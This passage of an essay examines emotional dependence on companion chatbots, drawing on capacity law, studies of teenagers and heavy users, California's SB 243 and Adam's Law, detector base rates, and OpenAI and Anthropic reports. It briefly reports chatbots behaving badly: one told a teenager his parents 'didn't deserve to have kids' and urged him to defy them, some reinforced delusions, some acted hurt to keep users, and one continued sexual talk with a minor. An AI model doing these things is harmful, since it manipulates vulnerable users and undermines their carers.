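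An isolated user can be right to endorse his dependence on a chatbot even if Jecker is wrong about friendship. Symons and Sanwoolu argue in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?* that anyone who believes they have a close personal relationship with an AI is mistaken. A friend who visits him on a Sunday afternoon gives up some of her limited time, and she owes him things that she doesn't owe a stranger. A chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once, so it gives up nothing to talk to him. But Symons and Sanwoolu accept that the most isolated people will probably be better off with an artificial companion if nobody can visit them. He would agree that he is missing what a human friend would give him.

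Overruling him would also be insulting. If a healthy neighbour with a busy social life tells him that he only thinks he is content, she is claiming to know his life better than he does, though she has never lived it. She could avoid the insult by making the second complaint, that he deserves more company than he gets, which doesn't question his judgement.

Even if his preference were sour grapes, taking the companion away might not help him. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* defines a well-being adaptive preference as one that a person would be better off giving up if he then got what he came to want instead. The second step is the hard one, because a volunteer who persuades the man that he is starved of human company and then doesn't come back leaves him wanting something he can't have. Removal alone might distress him as it did the users who lost Replika's old personality or GPT-4o, many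 of whom had other people to turn to.

### Reasons to doubt it

Loneliness hurts, but it also makes people want to look for company. Symons and Sanwoolu worry that a chatbot could relieve loneliness just enough to weaken that desire, much as social media does just enough to keep most people from being bored. Dunigan Folk, who co-wrote both the student trial and the year-long study that linked loneliness and chatbot use in both directions, told 404 Media that chatbots might be a kind of "social junk food".

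If the man has nobody to contact, loneliness can't push him toward anyone, and he loses nothing by relieving it. Few people are that cut off, though. He may have a cousin he hasn't called since a funeral, and the companion makes that call easier to put off. He could be right every evening that talking to the companion is more pleasant than calling, and still end up losing the relationship.

The companion may also weaken other people's motives to visit him. If his niece hears that he has something to talk to, she may feel less guilty about not visiting. He could endorse his use of the chatbot without learning about this effect, so his reflection wouldn't correct for it.

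Users rarely report that a chatbot has replaced people. In a group comprising most of the students surveyed by Maples and colleagues, 23% said that Replika had stimulated their relationships with other people and 8% that it had displaced them, while the rest mentioned neither. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, only 1.1% explicitly described replacing human relationships, though 9.5% described emotional dependency or addiction. The low figures for displacement are only mildly reassuring, because nobody asked the Reddit users about it and people may not notice that they have gradually stopped calling a friend or relative.

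Isolated people may have the most to gain and the most to lose from chatbots. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites studies in which people with small social networks or severe social anxiety felt the greatest relief from isolation. It also cites researchers who suspect that constant validation gradually shifts users' preferences away from people. Sahandi and Banks cite other work suggesting that heavy, dependent use displaces human contact most among people who already have little support. These findings are compatible, because someone can feel less alone while seeing fewer people.

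Companies have reason to want isolated customers like him. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's app reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for the others. A companion app can become such a customer's only company, and a firm that earns more the longer he talks has little commercial reason to help him meet people.

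De Freitas suggests that elderly users who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable to a companion that acts hurt when they leave, because they have few other outlets for caring. He argues that a chatbot could displace human contact by using up a person's care, as well as by comforting them. He proposes testing whether users who feel responsible for their companion withdraw from people more than users who only find it comforting.

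Lott and Hasselberger argue that this kind of care is misplaced. A friend wants what is good for the other person for that person's own sake, but software has no good of its own, so nobody can sensibly be a friend to it. They conclude that seeking a technological fix for loneliness is misguided, and that "friend-tools" may make people worse at friendship. The claim that these tools may make people worse at friendship is causal, so it needs evidence as well as argument. Their case against a technological fix is persuasive about friendship but less so about loneliness, since a radio isn't a friend either, and many people who live alone keep one on for the voices.

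### Support that leaves other options open

Much of this disagreement is about companions that *replace* people. A companion that helped the man reach people would address the worry about his motives and still be available on nights when nobody called. It could help him write to a former colleague or find a telephone befriending service, and it could let him go without complaint when someone visited.

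Some evidence suggests that chatbots can have this effect. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellbeing companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without the app. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18% had used AI companions to practise social interaction. One student surveyed by Maples and colleagues said that Replika's advice made it easier to handle stress in a relationship. De Freitas considers this the most tentative part of the research, because few studies compare a chatbot's effects on the rest of a person's life with those of other kinds of support.

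None of these people were housebound. The college students had others at their university to feel connected to, and the student with the helpful advice already had a partner. A chatbot can give a shy person the confidence to speak to people nearby, but it can't bring people to someone who is alone. For the housebound man, whoever arranges the calls and visits would have to do most of the work of connecting him with others.

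Lott and Hasselberger would still object that this compromise treats loneliness as something to fix with a tool, however well the tool behaves. Someone who accepts e-friendship might find it patronising if the companion kept steering the man towards people after he had said he was happy as he was. But in practice, both sides could accept leaving him his companion and offering him a caller.

Researchers could test whether companion chatbots compete with human contact. They could recruit housebound people who have neither a chatbot nor a regular caller, offer all of them a regular volunteer caller, and give a random half a companion chatbot as well. If the people with chatbots skipped more calls or left the scheme sooner than the others, that would give real support to the worry that chatbots weaken people's motive to seek company. If they kept up the calls just as well and found their nights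 easier, it would be hard to see what they had lost.

The caller would also help the man judge his own case. After six months of Tuesday phone calls, he would have tried an alternative and would have another person's opinion to compare with the chatbot's. If he still said he wouldn't want to be without the companion, there would be little reason to call his preference adaptive. He might instead find that he opened it less often on Tuesdays. That wouldn't show he had been wrong to rely on it before the calls began.

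## Users who cannot reflect independently

The housebound man has few options, but he can think clearly about them. Some users can't do that, at least for now. A 15-year-old, a man in a psychotic episode and a woman with dementia might all say they are glad to have a companion chatbot, but each case gives a different reason to doubt that they would say the same on reflection.

### The legal test of capacity

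Courts and doctors often have to settle whether a person can decide something for herself, and English law offers a usable model for the capacity condition. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person can make a decision if she can do four things:

- *understand* the information relevant to it;
- *retain* that information;
- *use or weigh* it in reaching a decision;
- *communicate* the decision, whether by talking, by sign language or in some other way.

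The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. For a companion chatbot, it would presumably include the price, the fact that the companion is software, and the possibility that long evenings with it may leave less time for friends. A person understands this information well enough if she can follow an explanation in simple words or pictures. Remembering it for only a short time does not by itself make her unable to decide.

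A person who lacks one of the four abilities lacks legal capacity only if the cause is "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain". Loneliness and infatuation don't count as impairments. A healthy adult whose companion chatbot has criticized her family for a year therefore keeps her legal capacity, even though she fails the independence condition. The legal test can substitute for only one of the five conditions.

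Capacity also depends on the decision and when it is made. A woman may be able to decide whether to chat this evening but not whether to give the chatbot her bank details, though on a better day she may be able to decide both. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide by the mental health charity Mind, explains that friends and family can assess a person's capacity for everyday decisions, while a doctor may need to assess it for decisions such as medical treatment. Whether to talk to a chatbot is usually an everyday decision, so the assessor will often be a daughter or a carer with no training.

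Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, everyone is presumed to have capacity, and an unwise decision doesn't by itself rebut that presumption. Nobody may infer a lack of capacity merely from a person's age, appearance, diagnosis or behaviour. Vulnerable people therefore don't necessarily lack capacity. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in roughly one in 300 Claude conversations, but most people who are grieving, frightened or ill can still understand what a chatbot is and weigh up whether to use it.

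In one respect, the endorsement test is more demanding than the law, which mostly concerns decisions someone has to make now. Emotional dependence builds up over months, so judging it means comparing this year with last year. A woman with a poor memory might have full legal capacity to decide whether to talk to a chatbot tonight and still be unable to say whether the habit has been good for her.

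### Teenagers

A 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every day after school can understand and remember nearly everything an adult could tell her about it. But she will find it harder to weigh consequences she has never experienced, such as how four years of effortless company might affect her patience with people. She is also still working out her values, and the chatbot may influence them. These difficulties fade gradually over years, at different ages in different people.

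Many teenagers nonetheless reflect on their chatbot use. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They narrowed these to 3,930 posts that seemed to come from teenagers and dealt with relationships with chatbots or possible overreliance on them, and took 17,053 quotations from them. A language model classified writers as aged 13 to 17 using clues such as mentions of exams and parents. In a test, about 95% of the posts it put in this group belonged there, but nobody verified any writer's age. The researchers paraphrased the quotations they published to protect the writers, so little can be inferred from the exact wording.

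Many of the writers objected to their own habits. One was using a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing the chatbot even though exams were close. A third did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were still thinking about the chatbot in class. One said the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations.

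Some teenagers objected to more than the lost time. One felt they had turned against the person they wanted to be, which is a very direct second-order judgement in Frankfurt's sense. Another was becoming more like the characters they played than they were comfortable with. Kirk and colleagues worried that a chatbot might change people's standards without their noticing, but at least these two teenagers had noticed.

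Others explained benefits just as well. One tried out different pronouns in a chat, found it less awkward than trying them with a person, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then told their crush how they felt.

In an earlier study from the same group, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) read 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. In 60 of them (18.9%), the writer was frustrated at using the app too much and being unable to stop. Thirty-six asked for advice on quitting, and 15 described quitting and going back. One teenager had deleted the app many times but always reinstalled it when feeling low.

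Neither study can show how common such complaints are. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", and those in the earlier study also searched for "quit" and "unhealthy". A contented teenager has little reason to use those words, or to post at all. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) mentions a survey in which nearly a third of teenagers found talking to an AI companion at least as satisfying as talking to friends, and presumably many of them would say they approve of their use of it.

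A teenager's disapproval of her own dependence on a chatbot deserves more weight than her approval, because the main reason to doubt her judgement is that she may overlook drawbacks that appear later. Learning about those drawbacks might change her mind if she approves, but it is unlikely to if she already objects to the ones she can see.

One exception is when a girl rejects her companion only because her classmates would laugh at it, since the judgement may then be more theirs than hers. Some of the teenagers in the earlier study were ashamed of their use, and one kept quiet about it for fear of what people would think. Another resisted this sort of pressure and asked whether the habit was really bad if it brought joy.

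The teenagers' accounts also suggest that some of the attachment depends on what else is in their lives. In 18 of the 318 posts, the writer used Character.AI less after making friends, starting a relationship or getting busy with other things. Often they felt less need for it without having decided to stop.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known case about a teenager's attachment to a chatbot is a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the claims, his mother alleges that he formed a strong bond with a character on Character.AI, came to see it as a romantic partner and gave up offline activities. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true or how far the chatbot contributed to his death.

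If the allegations are accurate, asking him whether he endorsed the relationship would have offered little protection, because a boy in love will probably say yes. People around him could in principle have seen his alleged withdrawal from other activities, whatever he said about the chatbot. That is a reason to pay attention to a teenager's life as well as their opinion of it. But withdrawal has many causes, including depression, and one case can't show how often a strong attachment leads to anything like this.

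### People in crisis or with delusions

Suppose a man becomes convinced during a psychotic episode that his companion chatbot is a conscious being imprisoned by the company. His brother explains that it is software. The man understands the explanation and can repeat it an hour later, but he believes it is part of a cover-up. He can't use or weigh the information, so his approval of the companion rests on a belief that evidence can't change.

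An acute crisis can also impair reflection, even without any false belief. A suicidal woman may know what a chatbot is but be unable to care about anything beyond the next hour. Or she may still be able to think clearly. Distress alone doesn't show that she lacks capacity, so someone has to assess whether she does.

For both of them the problem is often temporary, lasting hours, weeks or months. The law requires anyone deciding on behalf of a person who lacks capacity to consider whether she is likely to regain it, and when. The question of whether a dependence is good for her can usually wait until she does, but she needs to be kept safe in the meantime. How an assistant should respond to signs of danger is a separate matter from whether she approves of relying on it.

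Waiting is a poor plan if the chatbot is keeping the man ill. In the Claude study, most people who had adopted a delusion with the model's encouragement still believed it at the end of the conversation. If his companion agrees every night that the company has imprisoned it, he may not recover while he goes on talking to it. But abruptly removing the companion could confirm his suspicions and take away something that calms him. His brother would do better to start by getting him medical help than by deleting the app.

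Once he is well, he can answer for himself. He may be appalled by what the companion told him, or he may say that it kept him company when everyone else was frightened of him, or both.

### Lasting cognitive impairment

An 82-year-old woman with dementia talks to a companion chatbot every afternoon. She asks the same questions about her late husband, and the chatbot answers them every time. She can say that she enjoys the conversation, and on a good day she may well have capacity to decide whether to have it. The main problem is that she can't remember whether she used to spend her afternoons with a neighbour, so she can't meet the time condition.

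Her memory will probably get worse, though not at a steady rate. If she is clearer in the mornings, her daughter should ask her about the companion then. Eventually she may be unable to reflect on it and able only to show whether she likes it.

A young man with a learning disability may remember his conversations well but believe that the companion chose him and would be lonely without him. This difficulty may be lifelong, but a patient explanation or experience could reduce it. If a friend opens the same app and the character greets her just as warmly, he may realise at once that it did not choose him. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* states that nobody can be labelled incapable simply because they have a learning disability or a brain injury, and he may need only a better explanation.

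The surveys of heavy users offer little help with either of them. Participants had to complete long questionnaires about their habits and feelings, so anyone who couldn't do that would be missing from the data.

### Parents and guardians

When a user can't answer reliably, someone else may have to answer for her, normally a parent if she is a child. A good parent knows her, cares how her life turns out, and can remember what she was like before the companion. The powers to act for others under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* mostly don't apply to people under 16, so the law largely leaves the 15-year-old's case to her family and to other rules about children.

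Parents often lack the information they would need. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues cite research showing that teenagers rarely tell their parents about their chatbot use, and that parents misunderstand what chatbots can do and overestimate the safeguards. A parent may also be the reason for the habit. Some teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' own study had created a chatbot to act as a father or mother because their own was absent or unkind. The teenager who tried out pronouns in a chat might have had parents who would have stopped the conversation that helped most.

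A chatbot can also undermine the authority of the parent who is supposed to judge it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes a newspaper report about an autistic 17-year-old whose mother was suing over his use of Character.AI. After he mentioned that his parents limited his screen time, one character suggested that "they didn't deserve to have kids", and others urged him to fight the rules.

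Even a loving and well-informed parent judges from her own point of view. She might forbid a companion chatbot because she finds it sad, when her daughter, fully informed and ten years older, would have been glad of it. To judge on her daughter's behalf, she has to work out what her daughter would come to think, which is easy to confuse with what she would like her daughter to think.

### The person's earlier or later self

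A person who has lost capacity may have left instructions. The man with psychosis is well placed to do this if his episodes recur, because he has been through one and knows what he is deciding about. While he is well, he can write that his brother should take over his account as soon as he starts saying that the companion is a prisoner.

The woman with dementia is a harder case. Suppose she wrote at 70 that she would hate to end up talking to a machine, but at 82 her face lights up whenever the companion speaks. The law requires a decision-maker to consider her past and present wishes, particularly anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity. It doesn't give priority to either. An advance decision to refuse treatment can be binding, but a note about chatbots would be only one thing to consider.

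Her earlier statement deserves weight because she thought about it, and her present pleasure deserves weight because she is the one who would lose the companion. The reason she wrote the note should probably decide which matters more. If she expected the conversations to be dreary, she was wrong, and the note has lost most of its force. If she never wanted anyone to deceive her, even kindly, her enjoyment doesn't remove the objection. Her daughter could respect that objection by making sure the companion never claims to be a person or to have known her husband.

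The young man with the lifelong disability has never had greater capacity, so there is no earlier, more considered view of his to consult. The 15-year-old will have greater capacity later, but nobody can ask for that later view yet. A later view is much more useful when the loss of capacity is short, because the person can soon be asked. The man with psychosis may be able to give his own answer within weeks.

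### Help with deciding

A person should be helped to decide before anyone decides for her, because the answer is then still her own. The *Mental Capacity Act* allows someone to be treated as unable to decide only after all practicable steps to help her have failed. A helper can choose a quiet morning, use photographs, and break one large question into smaller ones. "Do you like talking to it?" and "Would you rather Joan came round?" are easier to answer than "Do you endorse your dependence on this chatbot?"

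An aunt might help the 15-year-old reflect by asking what she would tell a friend in the same situation. The girl could also record for a month how she slept and whom she saw, which would give her some of the experience she lacks.

But help can't restore the memories of last year that the woman with dementia has lost, or make the man with psychosis believe his brother. A helper can also steer the person's answers, often without meaning to. If the daughter dislikes the companion, the way she asks about Joan may show it. The companion itself is probably the most patient helper available, since it could explain things at any hour in whatever words the woman prefers, but it would then be guiding her judgement of itself.

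### A best-interests judgement

When a person can't make a decision even with help, someone else has to judge what would be best for her. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires the decision-maker to involve her as far as possible and to consider her wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her decision, and anything else she would have been likely to consider. Where practicable and appropriate, he must also consult people who care for her, anyone she has named, and anyone who holds a power of attorney for her.

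The decision-maker is largely estimating what the user would have endorsed, not simply applying his own idea of a good old age. But her probable view is one consideration among several, and he may conclude that something she would have chosen is bad for her.

The procedure depends on other people. If the woman with dementia has outlived her family and friends, there may be nobody who knows whether she used to value company or solitude. The law provides independent advocates for people with nobody suitable to consult, but mainly when the health service or a council proposes serious medical treatment or a long-term move. Probably nobody would appoint one because a woman spends six hours a day talking to Replika.

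In practice, the decision may then fall to a care home. Its staff may be kind, but they also have less work when a resident is happily talking to a tablet. The chat history might be the fullest record of what she thinks, because she has told the companion more about her life than she has told any carer. But reading it would intrude on her privacy, and the companion's replies helped shape what she said. The company that holds the chat history also earns money if she keeps using the companion.

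Substitutes for a user's own reflection are weakest for the people who need them most. One woman with dementia may have a daughter who can describe what she was like at 60 and a neighbour who will visit if asked. For a woman with neither, a stranger can still judge whether she seems calmer or more upset after talking to the chatbot, whether she misses meals, and whether she would accept a visitor. These observations could show whether the dependence is harming her, but not what she would endorse.

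### California's fixed protections

A company with millions of users can't carry out this kind of inquiry for each of them. Legislators have mostly chosen fixed protections that apply to a whole group, whatever its members think.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The bill requires every operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also tell the user that they are talking to AI and take reasonable measures against sexual content. During a continuing interaction, it must send the minor a notification, by default at least every three hours, that "reminds the user to take a break" and that the chatbot isn't human.

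The final text never uses the word "dependence", and the reminder is the closest it comes to addressing it. A girl who talks to her companion chatbot for two hours every day after school would never trigger the reminder. The California State Assembly's *SB 243*, an analysis of an earlier and tougher version of the bill, describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging users to engage more. The legislature left that duty out of the law it passed.

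On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a successor known as Adam's Law, named for Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law replaces the earlier duties towards minors with stricter ones. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for no more than an hour at a stretch and two hours a day. The chatbot can't send push notifications or remember earlier conversations, though the memory rule has some exceptions from the age of 16. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

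The daily limit is still generous. Two hours a day comes to 14 hours a week, more than twice the average among the adults in Sahandi and Banks's survey. The other two defaults may reduce dependence more. Without unprompted messages, the companion can't draw a user back after she leaves. If its memory of her is also erased each day, it is harder for her to treat it as a friend with a shared past.

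Adam's Law in effect replaces the child's endorsement with the parent's decision, so it depends on parents to judge well. A mother who wants some peace can switch the limits off. A child whose parents never set up an account must keep the defaults, however good her reasons for wanting something else. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) also reports that operators must in certain cases notify parents if a child threatens to harm herself. This could save lives, but it could also stop a teenager who is afraid of her parents from speaking up.

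### China's rules and Character.AI's age limit

China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 dealt with dependence much more directly than SB 243 does. It would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if users showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. Providers would also have had to encourage elderly users to name an emergency contact.

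Such a duty could cover the woman with dementia and the man with psychosis, whom an age limit misses. But to carry it out, a provider would have to monitor intimate conversations, and it might intervene against the wishes of a user such as the widower.

Character.AI used to admit users from the age of 13, or 16 in the European Union, but in November 2025 it began restricting open-ended chat for everyone under 18. Because the restriction depends only on age, the company doesn't have to work out which teenagers are dependent or ask their parents.

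Teenagers had mixed opinions of age restrictions in the accounts Namvarpour and colleagues collected. Some accepted that platforms should set sensible limits for younger users and block sexual material. One chatbot had continued to use sexual language after a teenager told it they were underage. But teenagers also objected to losing everything at once. One had used an app to manage their mental health and could no longer do so as a minor. Another stopped using a platform after it asked for a face scan, because they feared exposing personal information. None of this shows that the restrictions did more harm than good, since a teenager who was better off without the app might never have posted about it.

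Newsom raised a broader objection in 2025, when he vetoed a bill that would have barred offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes his warning that the bill might lead to a total ban, and that adolescents need to learn how to interact with AI safely. The endorsement test gives his point some support, because a person who has never used a companion has no experience to judge it by when she turns 18. But she could get that experience from an hour a day with a chatbot that doesn't claim to love her, without having unlimited access at 13.

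Fixed rules are a reasonable choice for children because wrongly excluding a child is easier to correct than wrongly allowing access. A 16-year-old who would have endorsed her companion loses it for two years, but one who becomes harmfully dependent may lose friends and schooling that are hard to recover. The same reasoning would not justify excluding the woman with dementia, because her exclusion would be permanent.

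These rules make little use of teenagers' own complaints about their habits. A 15-year-old who wants to cut down could set a limit stricter than the legal one that she couldn't lift until the next day, as smartphone users did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Namvarpour and colleagues also propose that users should be able to pause, reset or leave a companion without it acting hurt. A company could offer both options without deciding whether the teenager's approval counts, because it would be acting on her wish to stop.

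## Applying the test in a conversation

To apply Anthropic's endorsement test, a chatbot has to guess from a few messages what a particular person would say on reflection, whereas an age limit treats every 15-year-old alike. The chatbot usually has to reply within seconds. It has only text to go on, often from a single conversation, and can't check its guess with someone who knows the person.

### What an assistant has to go on

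The best evidence is the user's own statement that she wants to cut down. If the office worker asked in the spring for help keeping to twenty minutes, and has said the same several times since, an assistant can reasonably treat that as her considered view until she changes it. If she writes at eleven at night that she should be in bed, she may only be grumbling.

Distress at a limit is weaker evidence. A user who panics when her free messages run out may be dependent without minding it, or may just resent having to pay.

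A user's remarks about other people can help show whether he has real alternatives. If he mentions choir practice and a row with his son, he evidently has some company, though someone who mentions nobody may have just as much. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that only 22% of people seeking personal guidance mentioned having turned to another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional. An assistant that took silence as a sign of isolation would probably be wrong about many of the rest. "Nobody else understands me" is more informative, though the housebound man might say it simply to describe his week.

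A chatbot that remembers past sessions can notice a change. If the widower used to talk about his Thursdays and hasn't mentioned them since June, the chatbot has reason to ask about them. But he may have stopped mentioning them because there was little to tell, and the chatbot knows only what he has typed to it. A user may also feel watched when a chatbot brings up something she confessed in March.

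An assistant can also simply ask, though an answer typed to a companion at midnight is less independent than one given after a break.

### Fourteen signs of overreliance

Nguyen and colleagues offer the most detailed list so far of behaviours to look for, with 14 drawn from 44 published studies. Three to five annotators read each of the 114 conversations and marked every message in which a user showed one of them. The table covers the 72 conversations (63.2%) with at least one behaviour.

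| Behaviour | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a real companion | 58 |
| Sharing details of one's private life | 35 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 |
| Depending on it for comfort or closeness | 16 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings or important personal decisions | 13 |
| Visibly picking up a mood from it | 9 |
| Distress when it departs from its expected role | 8 |
| Hurt or anger after a conflict with it | 6 |
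| Calling it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 5 |
| Feeling less need to talk to other people | 5 |
| Saying that it fills a gap left by other people | 4 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 3 |
| Fear or grief about losing it, or about it changing | 2 |
| Returning compulsively after trying to stop | 1 |

The behaviours at the top are mild. One user was given the first label for asking a chatbot about its life as a spy and offering to listen. Anyone who wants advice about their marriage has to share some of their private life. So the 63.2% shows how common these behaviours are among people who donated their chats, but is weak evidence of how many of them had a problem. Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages that showed one of these behaviours.

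The last row, compulsive return, matters most for the endorsement test because it is the only behaviour on the list that comes close to recording the user's own objection. Nguyen and colleagues define it as difficulty cutting down, together with going back despite attempts to stop or knowledge of the harm. It appeared once, and annotators agreed about it less than about any other behaviour they could assess. People may seldom tell a chatbot that they tried to stop using it and failed, and a relapse is hard to see without records of several sessions.

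The annotators found harm in 12 conversations (10.5%). Some cases are clear, such as a man who told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and was asked for his name, or a woman who felt guilty for not making more time for her companion. But the list of harms also includes "dependency" and "attachment", so part of the overlap between overreliance and harm follows from the definition of harm. One example of dependency is a user in serious difficulty who thanked her chatbot for making her feel much better, but her gratitude wasn't a harm.

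### How well models detect them

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open-source language models could find the same behaviours. They ran the models on their own machines so that no other company received the conversations. A separate detector for each behaviour classified one message at a time, with up to five messages before and five after for context.

They scored each detector with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A detector passed if it scored at least 0.70 on the behaviour and the average of that score and its score for recognising messages *without* the behaviour was at least 0.80. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. No combination found any cases of the other two, compulsive return and feeling less need to talk to other people.

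This shows that the behaviours are definite enough for a machine to recognise, but a company would probably get worse results in practice. The researchers tried many combinations on the same data and reported the best one for each behaviour, which inflates the scores. Three of the successes were for behaviours that appeared in only two, three or four conversations. A live assistant also has to reply before the next five messages exist.

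The test sets also contained far more positive cases than real conversations do. One message in five showed the behaviour, so the researchers could compare common behaviours with rare ones. In the full collection, users called the AI uniquely understanding or irreplaceable in only 16 of 12,726 messages, or about one in 800. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the scores don't show how many flags would be correct when a behaviour is this rare.

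### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users and 0.15% of them, or 150 people, are emotionally dependent on it. A hypothetical detector flags 90% of dependent users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of other users unflagged (its specificity). It flags 135 of the 150 dependent users and 5% of the other 99,850, or about 4,990 people. About one in 38 flagged users, or 2.6%, is dependent.

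The same detector would easily pass Nguyen and colleagues' test. With one positive case in five, 82% of its flags would be correct and its F1 would be 0.86. A smaller share of its flags is correct in the second setting only because dependent people are much rarer there.

The 0.15% is OpenAI's October 2025 figure for heightened attachment, so the true share of dependent users could be higher or lower. OpenAI makes the same point about rare conditions in a footnote, saying it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Figures for Claude are similarly low. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*, Sharma and colleagues found emotional attachment in one in 1,200 interactions, and reliance and dependency in one in 2,500.

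Changing the setting or the rule changes the result a great deal:

| Setting and rule, for 100,000 users | Dependent users flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 0.15% dependent, one flag | 135 | 4,990 | 2.6% |
| Assistant, 0.15% dependent, flags in two separate weeks | 122 | 250 | 33% |
| Companion app, 14% dependent, one flag | 12,600 | 4,300 | 75% |

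The 14% figure is the share of Nguyen and colleagues' 114 conversations in which someone depended on the AI for comfort or closeness. It is a rough guide, because the users were volunteers and the definition includes people who only seek comfort. Still, a detector that is nearly useless on a general assistant might work acceptably on a companion app.

The second row assumes that the detector's mistakes in one week are unrelated to its mistakes in the next, but they would often be related. For example, a novelist who drafts love letters with ChatGPT would falsely trigger the detector every week for the same reason. Waiting for a second flag therefore helps, but by less than the table suggests.

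Even a perfect detector of dependence would flag the widower, who endorses his.

### Graduated responses

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that a chatbot respond to patterns that recur or combine, and that it match its response to the pattern. If a user keeps asking the chatbot to judge her feelings, it could ask what she thinks before giving an opinion, or offer several readings of the situation. If she starts describing it as the only one who understands her, it could encourage her to consider other sources of support. If changes in its behaviour keep upsetting her, it could remind her that a companion's memory or personality may change.

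They argue that a false alarm can itself do harm by interrupting or casting doubt on a relationship that someone finds supportive. A reflective question does little harm to a contented user, but restricting his access or alerting a third party could do a lot. More intrusive responses should therefore require stronger evidence, and automated detection alone should never justify the most serious ones. They also worry about who decides that reliance has become a problem, especially for people with few other sources of support.

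The advice is sensible, but it rests more on argument than on the researchers' data. Few of the histories were long enough to show a pattern developing, and the researchers say they can't tell whether recurring behaviours predict later harm. They also didn't test any of the responses on users. The paper discloses that one of its two supervising authors, Munmun De Choudhury, sits on OpenAI's expert council on wellbeing and AI.

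Finding recurring patterns also requires keeping records of intimate conversations. A company could use a list of its most attached users to protect them or to sell them things. Nguyen and colleagues ask for transparency, user control and as little stored data as possible. A short record that she asked for help cutting down would serve the office worker better than a dependence score she never sees.

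### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT to encourage real-world connection when a conversation shows signs of emotional reliance, and has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. More than 170 clinicians helped with this and related mental health work, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating replies. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

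It reported these results for an update to GPT-5 that month:

- In ordinary traffic, replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance became about 80% less common, by its own estimate.
- On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader judged 97% of replies compliant, compared with 50% for the August version.
- Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o, in a comparison of 507 responses.

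OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic. The clinicians' comparison is the most persuasive of the three because people outside the company judged the replies, although OpenAI set up the exercise. Across its mental health topics, pairs of clinicians agreed between 71% and 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A score of 97% therefore means replies nearly always followed OpenAI's guidelines, which many clinicians might have written a little differently.

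None of these figures measures what happened to users. A model could score well by telling everyone to see more of their friends, whether or not they had any. In one published example, a user says he would rather talk to AIs than to real people. The model replies, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." It says that he deserves connection with others, then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The question is good because his answer would help show whether he is, for example, shy or housebound. The model might have done better to ask it before giving advice.

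### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and classed 2.9% as *affective*, meaning that people sought things like company, counselling, coaching or relationship advice. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Some long conversations that began as coaching or counselling turned into companionship.

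Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, for example when a user asked for dangerous dieting advice. Users' language tended to be slightly more positive in their last three messages than in their first three. Anthropic notes that this could be because people describe a problem first and discuss it more neutrally later.

The study cannot show whether anyone was dependent. Anthropic states that it did not study emotional dependency and lacked data on individual users over time. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that no type of affective conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user. The researchers almost never had two conversations from the same person, so a nightly user would have looked like someone who used Claude once.

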